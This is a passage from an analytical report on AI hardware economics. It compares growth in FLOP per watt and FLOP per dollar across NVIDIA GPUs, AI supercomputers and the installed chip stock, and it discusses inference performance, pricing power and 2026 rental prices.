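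Comparisons of new chips with old ones often include such software gains. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) describes NVIDIA's measurements on recorded sessions of AI agents writing software, where inputs can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. On the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The Blackwell Ultra rack delivered up to 15 times as much per megawatt as Hopper, the generation of the H100.

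| Step | Gain in throughput per megawatt, per NVIDIA | Rated gain in FLOP per watt, best format of each |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Blackwell Ultra | up to 15 | 3.8 (FP8 to FP4) |
| Blackwell Ultra to Rubin | up to 30 | 1.4 (FP4) |

The last rating is based on an assumed 2,300 watts for Rubin. At 1,800 watts, the gain would be 1.8-fold. The Rubin results were early, and SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not yet reviewed them. The two gains may not multiply to a 450-fold improvement over Hopper, because each is a maximum and they may occur at different response speeds.

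Koparkar credits the gains to NVIDIA's joint design of hardware and software. Some of the techniques avoid repeating work. For instance, a server can send an agent's next request to the GPUs that already hold the earlier part of its session, so they don't have to process it again. Using fewer operations for the same answer can save energy even when FLOP per joule doesn't change.

Another NVIDIA tool manages power across GPUs and racks, letting an operator install up to 40 percent more GPUs on the same power budget. This works only if the GPUs often draw less than their limits or the software holds them below those limits. In either case, calculating FLOP per watt from TDP would overstate the power such a site needs for its chips.

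### Leading AI supercomputers

A whole site also uses power for processors, network switches, cooling and voltage conversion. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's top ten when they started up between January 2019 and March 2025. They divided each system's peak dense 16-bit FLOP/s by the peak power its data center needs. Where owners had not reported the power, they estimated it from the number and type of chips.

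Performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), doubling every 2.4 years (1.9 to 3.1). The growth interval includes both Epoch AI's 40 percent a year for leading chips and the 28 percent a year for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs since 2017.

Pilz and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to better chips, since efficiency jumped whenever a new chip became available. They estimate that better cooling and power conversion added less than 5 percent a year, because data centers already lost little power to either. But this result partly follows from their method. For systems without reported power, they assume AI chips use a fixed share of the computing equipment's power, so they can't tell from their estimates whether switches or CPUs became more efficient independently of the chips.

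Comparing two leading systems gives a much slower rate. In January 2019 the leader was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 V100s and 13 megawatts of power. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s and an estimated 300 megawatts. Summit's rated performance comes to 0.27 trillion FLOP per joule and Colossus's to 0.66 trillion, a gain of about 2.5-fold in a little over six years, or 16 percent a year. (Pilz and colleagues print a figure for Summit that is ten times too high, but their ratio between the two systems is right.)

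Part of the difference comes from overhead. Summit needed 470 watts for each 300-watt chip, while the estimate for Colossus is 1,500 watts for each 700-watt chip. If Colossus had the same proportional overhead as Summit, the efficiency gain from Summit to Colossus would be 3.4-fold, or 22 percent a year.

The timing of purchases probably explains much of the rest. V100s supplied more than 90 percent of installed performance from 2019 to 2021, and H100s had passed 50 percent by July 2024. Most of the 3.4-fold gain in chip efficiency therefore came within about four years in the middle of the period. When data are flat, rise steeply and then flatten again, a line fitted to all the points is steeper than a line from the first system to the last.

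These system figures are a check on TDP because they include the power that a chip's rating leaves out, but they don't check utilization. Pilz and colleagues point out that efficiency in practice would be the FLOP/s a system achieves divided by its average power.

### The efficiency of the installed stock

In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at over 15 million H100-equivalents, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts. An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing that one H100 can do, usually counted in 8-bit operations. Division gives

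10 × 10⁹ watts ÷ 15 × 10⁶ = 667 watts per H100-equivalent

A site like Colossus needs about 1,500 watts per H100, so the 10 gigawatts can cover only the chips. If chips account for 50 to 70 percent of a data center's power, the whole stock would need 14 to 20 gigawatts. Google's figures for its Gemini models fall within that 50 to 70 percent range, where, according to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*, 58 percent of the energy went to TPUs and GPUs and the rest to CPUs, memory, spare capacity and overhead.

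At 667 watts, the stock's average efficiency was 2.97 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, 5 percent higher than a single H100's. The ratio is approximate because both of Epoch AI's totals are lower bounds, but it suggests that the average chip in use was about as efficient as one that first shipped more than three years earlier.

The mix of chips makes an average of 667 watts per H100-equivalent plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), companies had 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs at the end of 2025, roughly 40 percent of the total by FLOP/s. At NVIDIA's highest power settings, these need about 510 watts per H100-equivalent. The other chips would have to average about 770 watts to bring the overall figure to 667, which is reasonable for a mix of H100s, TPUs and older chips.

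Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recent figures are lower. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts growth in the latest year at 2.6-fold, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents.

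If the stock of chips grew 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, 15 million H100-equivalents in January would have become 36 to 45 million by early December. If all the additions needed about 500 watts per H100-equivalent, as chips of the B300's generation do, the whole stock would now need about 20 to 25 gigawatts, or 560 to 570 watts per H100-equivalent. Its rated efficiency would have risen by 17 to 20 percent in eleven months, which is slower than the trend for leading chips because older chips stay in use. Any Rubin GPUs among the additions would make the gain larger, since they need only about 260 watts per H100-equivalent in FP8.

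New sites are not necessarily more efficient than Colossus. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and about 1.1 gigawatts of power. That is about 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent, slightly more than at Colossus. The site may have more power than its current chips use, in which case its real efficiency is higher.

### Adding memory and communication

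In November 2026, Li also introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips for inference by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

Epoch AI's earlier model of inference shows why FLOP/s alone isn't enough. While a language model reads the prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel and arithmetic limits the speed. While it writes the answer, the limit is usually memory, which has to supply a stored record of the conversation as well as the weights. The model takes the time for each stage to be

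time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

Epoch AI applied this calculation to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 GPUs. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, memory limits the output of a GB200 rack until it serves about 870 users at once. Epoch then fitted the calculation to 111 real test runs of a closely related model and estimated that the hardware reached 65 percent of its peak arithmetic rate but only 30 percent of its peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes time lost in communication between GPUs. Using these percentages lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

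A GB300 rack has 50 percent more FP4 performance than a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth, 576 terabytes per second. At the GPUs' maximum power settings, 1,400 watts for the GB300 and 1,200 watts for the GB200, the GB300's rated FP4 efficiency is 29 percent higher. When memory bandwidth limits speed, however, both racks produce tokens at the same rate, so the GB300 would produce 14 percent fewer tokens per joule if the GPUs in both racks drew their maximum power. The GB300 might draw less than its maximum in that case. It also has over 50 percent more memory, so it can hold more conversations at once.

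Li estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through many steps with long inputs, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for agentic inference per unit of rated 8-bit computing capacity therefore rose 1.8-fold. If the rated efficiency of installed chips rose by about a fifth over the same year, their capacity for agentic inference per watt roughly doubled. Epoch AI had estimated in May that the memory bandwidth of the world's chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and their computing capacity 3.4-fold. Faster memory would therefore account for only part of the 1.8-fold increase, and better links between chips may account for much of the rest.

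FLOP per watt has probably understated recent progress in running AI agents, even though it overstated the H100's advantage in the FourCastNet runs. But an inference index requires assumptions about models and input lengths, and changing them can change a chip's score.

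## FLOP per watt compared with FLOP per dollar

Researchers disagree about whether price-performance, the computation a chip provides per dollar of hardware, has improved faster than FLOP per watt. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that it had, both for machine learning chips and for GPUs in general. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, found that price-performance grew more slowly than the 40 percent a year he estimated for FLOP per watt. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find that FLOP per watt improved faster among NVIDIA's data-center GPUs.

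| Estimate | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in FLOP per watt | Implied growth in dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2023, machine learning chips, FP32 | 39% (doubling in 2.1 years) | 26% (3.0 years) | −9% |
| Epoch AI 2023, general GPUs, FP32 | 32% (2.5 years) | 29% (2.7 years) | −2% |
| Rahman 2024, leading chips | 30% (2.6 years) | 40% (2.1 years) | 8% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all chips, FP16 | 40.8% (2.0 years) | 55% (1.6 years) | 10% |
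| Del Sozzo and colleagues, yearly best chips, FP16 | 37% (2.2 years) | 55.4% (1.57 years) | 13% |

### Dollars per watt

Both measures have FLOP/s on top, so dividing one by the other removes it:

(FLOP/s ÷ watts) ÷ (FLOP/s ÷ dollars) = dollars ÷ watts

Efficiency therefore grows faster than price-performance whenever chip prices rise faster than chip power. For the best chips of each year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, release prices rose 22.7 percent a year and TDP rose 8.6 percent. Across all their chips, prices rose 14.8 percent a year and TDP rose 4.6 percent. Epoch AI's doubling times for machine learning chips imply instead that inflation-adjusted prices fell by about 3 percent a year while power rose by about 7 percent.

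The number format cannot explain the disagreement if a study uses the same chips and ratings for both measures. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FLOP per watt grew faster than FLOP per dollar both in FP32 (45 versus 31.3 percent a year) and in FP64 on chips with few FP64 units (14 versus 4.9 percent a year).

The ranking of individual chips depends on the number format. Epoch AI found that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card, had the best FP32 price-performance in its 2023 data. In INT4, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the AMD card.

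### How researchers got their prices

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI built the largest of these price datasets in 2022 by merging the catalog of Sun and colleagues with one from the Median Group, a research organization. After removing duplicates and chips from before 2006, they had 470 GPUs with both a price and an FP32 rating.

| GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar (years) | 95% confidence interval |
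|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| All with an FP16 rating, FP16 | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69 to 3.62 |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best FLOP/s per dollar each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu trusted the estimate of 2.46 years most. They suspected that the machine learning chips seemed to improve faster partly because laboratories had started buying better GPUs. Earlier estimates for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The 1.5-year estimate came from the Median Group, which corrected errors in its data after Hobbhahn and Besiroglu pointed them out. Another estimate, 1.8 years for one kind of FP16 operation, was based on nine data points.

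For the 2023 study, Epoch AI used a chip's release price where it had one, adjusted it for inflation and spread it over two years of use. Spreading every price over the same period changes the level but not the growth rate. Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, were available only for rent. For these, Epoch AI took Google Cloud's rental price on July 3, 2023, and assumed that 40 percent of it was profit. Under this method, a rent of $2 an hour is equivalent to a purchase price of about $21,000:

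$2 × 0.6 × 17,520 hours = $21,024

Using rental prices from a single date is a weakness. A TPU from 2017 probably rented for less in 2023 than when it was new, which would make the old chip look too cheap and the trend too slow.

Rahman's estimate of 30 percent a year is based on server prices. Epoch AI divided the price of a DGX, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, by eight, then adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data (2026) adjusts for inflation with US consumer prices instead.

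Including the server can make a rise in GPU prices look smaller. Suppose a GPU's price goes from $5,700 to $34,000 while the rest of the server stays at $8,000 per GPU. The GPU's price rises sixfold, but the total only triples. TDP covers only the GPU, so Rahman's two growth rates cover slightly different equipment. They probably cover different sets of chips too, since the efficiency estimate includes TPUs and only NVIDIA sells DGX servers.

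Del Sozzo and colleagues used release prices from online databases and other websites, not adjusted for inflation. They describe prices as one of the hardest parts of their work. NVIDIA typically announces no retail price for its top data-center GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers found prices for 68 of their 102 chips and left the other 34 out of the per-dollar trends. They estimated the B300's price from that of an eight-GPU system.

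### Which differences could reverse the order

Inflation affects the comparison only where the two rates are close. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2025. Adjusting for this would raise the growth in FP16 per dollar among the yearly best chips from 37 to about 41 percent, still far below the 55.4 percent per watt. Inflation would need to have averaged 13 percent a year to close the gap. For Epoch AI's general GPUs, removing an adjustment of 2 percent a year would lower growth per dollar from 32 to about 29 percent, the same as growth per watt.

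Chance could also account for some of price-performance's lead in the 2023 study. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for doubling times on machine learning chips are 1.6 to 2.9 years for FLOP per dollar and 2.7 to 3.3 years for FLOP per watt, so they overlap slightly. If the two errors were independent, the gap between the slopes would be about 1.6 standard errors, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The price trend also uses only 33 chips, while the efficiency trend uses 43. The ten or more chips without a price may have been mostly expensive ones sold through private deals, in which case the price trend is too favorable.

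Missing prices seem less of a problem in the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues. Multiplying the growth factors for FP16 per dollar and for price gives the speed growth of the 68 priced chips:

1.408 × 1.148 = 1.616

That is 61.6 percent a year, nearly the same as the 62.3 percent for all 102 chips. The 34 missing chips could have had unusual prices, but the order would reverse only if price growth fell from 14.8 to below 4.6 percent a year.

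The comparison depends most on the type of chip. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's 2022 data, FLOP/s doubled every 2.31 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 2.46 years, so the price of a typical GPU rose by about 2 percent a year. Baily and three co-authors found that prices fell by 1 percent a year across GPUs of all classes. Most of these are consumer and office cards, which compete for buyers with fairly fixed budgets. Their power draw, meanwhile, has risen slowly. Prices of NVIDIA's flagship data-center GPUs rose by more than 20 percent a year. Epoch AI's machine learning chips include both consumer and data-center GPUs, along with rented TPUs.

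The studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Price-performance probably improved somewhat faster than efficiency in the wider GPU market up to the early 2020s, but it improved clearly more slowly than efficiency among the data-center GPUs that now do most AI work.

### Five NVIDIA flagships

The next table shows both measures from NVIDIA's first data-center GPU to the Blackwell generation. The C870, B200 and B300 prices come from Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, where the C870 and B200 prices are calculated from FLOP/s per dollar. The P100 and H100 prices come from Epoch AI. The P100 is the 250-watt version for standard server slots. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

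| Chip | Dense FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | TDP (watts) | Price | Billion FLOP per joule | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 (2007) | 0.35 | 171 | $1,500 | 2.0 | 0.23 | 9 |
| P100 (2016) | 19 | 250 | $5,700 | 76 | 3.3 | 23 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 700 | $34,000 | 1,413 | 29 | 49 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 1,000 | $45,000 | 2,250 | 50 | 45 |
| B300 (2025) | 2,250 | 1,100 | $55,000 | 2,045 | 41 | 50 |

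From the C870 to the B200, FLOP per watt rose about 1,100-fold, or 51 percent a year, and FLOP/s per dollar rose about 216-fold, or 37 percent a year. The gains differ by a factor of five because the price rose 30-fold and the power less than sixfold. Errors in the price data are very unlikely to change which measure grew faster, because the B200 would have had to cost less than about $8,800 for FLOP/s per dollar to keep up with FLOP per watt.

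All of the rise in dollars per watt came before 2023. Whether FLOP per watt or FLOP per dollar has risen faster since then depends on small differences in price. From the H100 to the B200, FLOP per watt rose 59 percent and FLOP per dollar rose 72 percent. The two would have risen equally if the H100 had cost $31,500. Epoch AI lists it at $34,000 on release in 2022, but its sales data use $30,000 for 2023. At that price, FLOP per watt would have risen slightly more.

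In November 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the watts consumed per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat because FLOP per watt and FLOP per dollar have improved at about the same rate. That fits the last three chips in the table but not 2016 to 2022, when the watts per dollar of NVIDIA's flagship fell by more than half, according to Epoch AI's own prices.

According to the same overview, the H100 provides seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, but the table shows a gain of less than nine times in FP16. The larger figure apparently compares the H100's 8-bit rating with the P100's 16-bit rating.

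### Pricing power

A more efficient chip uses less electricity per operation, and NVIDIA cannot take that saving back from the chip's owner because it does not sell the electricity, but it does set the chip's price. If a new GPU does twice the work of the old one and buyers have no good alternative, NVIDIA can charge up to about twice as much before they would be better off with the old one. In that extreme case, FLOP per watt could double while FLOP per dollar stayed the same.

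The highest price a buyer should accept for a new chip can be written as

P₁ = (F₁ / F₀) · (P₀ + e · W₀) − e · W₁

where P is price, F is speed, W is power and e is the cost of running one watt over the chip's life. The subscript 0 marks the old chip and 1 the new one. Epoch AI found that leading chips remained in use for training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release. One watt drawn for four years at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2.80.

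The most a buyer could justify paying for a B200 instead of a $30,000 H100 is about $70,000. NVIDIA charged $45,000, or $15,000 more than for the H100, for a chip worth about $40,000 more to the buyer, so by this estimate the buyer kept more than half of the gain. The calculation assumes that buyers can get as many H100s as they want at $30,000, and it leaves out servers and buildings. A company short of power would pay more for the B200 because its site could then do more work, and Google's engineers now favor performance per watt for a similar reason.

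Electricity has little effect on this calculation because it is a small part of the cost. Running a C870 at its full TDP for four years would use about $480 of electricity at the same rate, a third of the card's price. A B300 would use about $3,100, or 6 percent of its price. Del Sozzo and colleagues inferred from their trends that hardware purchases increasingly outweigh energy in the lifetime cost of computing, and suggested that someone confirm it. These figures support that inference, though cooling and the rest of the server would add to the energy bill.

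Companies that design their own chips provide evidence on NVIDIA's margin. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times as much. Google and Amazon pay roughly the production cost plus their manufacturing partners' margins, while NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's margin. Epoch AI notes that this comparison favors the TPU and Trainium, since an outside buyer would probably pay more for them.

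Performance per dollar also depends on which chips a customer is allowed to buy. The H20, which NVIDIA made for China under US export rules, gave buyers about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a B300 offers 5.16 times as much computing per dollar as an H20, and 2.57 times as much as an H200. When the United States agreed to let approved foreign customers buy the H200, it therefore halved their gap with the B300 in computing per dollar.

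Part of the price increase covers higher production costs. A B200 contains two large dies where an H100 has one, and the most expensive component of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which was in short supply by late 2025. Calculating how much of the increase came from higher costs would require NVIDIA's production costs for each generation, not just its flagship prices.

### Price-performance since 2023

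Epoch AI's newest estimate, on its November 2026 dashboard, is that performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent range for annual growth is 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars, which weights each of the 24 chips in the data by how much buyers spent on it. NVIDIA's prices come from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders.

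Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and H200, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Part of the gain came from price cuts on existing hardware, which leave FLOP per watt unchanged. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI's performance measure also raises the growth rate. For each number format, it multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, then takes the highest result as the chip's score. A chip that runs twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16 gets the same result in both. The GB300, the B300 design sold with a Grace CPU, runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its score is 50 percent higher than its FP8 speed would give. Scoring the GB300 by its FP8 speed and refitting the quarterly data lowers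 growth from 49 to 40 percent a year. Measured in FP8, the GB300 delivers about 12 percent less performance per dollar than the GB200.

Even so, FLOP per dollar has grown faster than FLOP per watt in recent years, based on Epoch AI's prices. The table compares the A100s, H100s, H200s, GB200s and GB300s that NVIDIA sold in the last quarters of 2023 and 2025. It uses TDPs of 1,200 watts for the GB200 and 1,400 watts for the GB300.

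| Score used for the GB300 | Growth per dollar, per year | Growth per watt, per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, as in Epoch AI's estimate | 61% | 33% |
| FP8 | 40% | 16% |

Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300, or $30 per watt, down from $43 per watt for an H100 in 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues give $55,000 for a B300, or $50 per watt. The GB300 and B300 are different versions of the same design, but the gap is so large that whether FLOP per watt or FLOP per dollar has grown faster since 2023 depends on whose prices are right.

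### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices are more recent and less favorable. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 per GPU-hour on November 28 and the B300 at $10.85. For the H100 in mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 on an index of actual transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53 across 36 listings. FLOP per dollar is a chip's rated FLOP/s multiplied by 3,600 seconds and divided by the hourly rent.

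| GPU and rent per hour | FP16 (10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar) | Fastest format (10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, $2.74 (transactions) | 1.30 | 2.60 (FP8) |
| H100, $3.53 (advertised) | 1.01 | 2.02 (FP8) |
| B200, $9.52 | 0.85 | 3.40 (FP4) |
| B300, $10.85 | 0.75 | 4.48 (FP4) |

At these rents, a customer who needs FP16 gets less computation per dollar from a B200 than from an H100, although the B200 does 59 percent more computation per joule. The newer chips are cheaper per operation only for work that can use FP4. The comparison is rough because the H100 and Blackwell prices are about six weeks apart and may have been calculated differently. Rents also change quickly, and in a week the B200's had risen 4.7 percent while the B300's had fallen 5.7 percent.

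High rents do not necessarily mean that NVIDIA has raised its prices, since a cloud company that already owns scarce chips can charge more for them. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a B200 running at its full TDP comes to 8 cents an hour, less than 1 percent of the rent.

Purchase prices estimated from these rents can also be far off. Epoch AI's 2023 method would convert $2.74 an hour into about $28,800 for an H100, close to the $26,000 that buyers paid in 2025. But it would convert $9.52 an hour into about $100,000 for a B200, more than twice the price in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data. From the H100 to the B200, FP16 price-performance fell by about a third when measured by rent, but when measured by purchase price it rose by 31 percent if the H100 costs $26,000 and by 72 percent if it costs $34,000.
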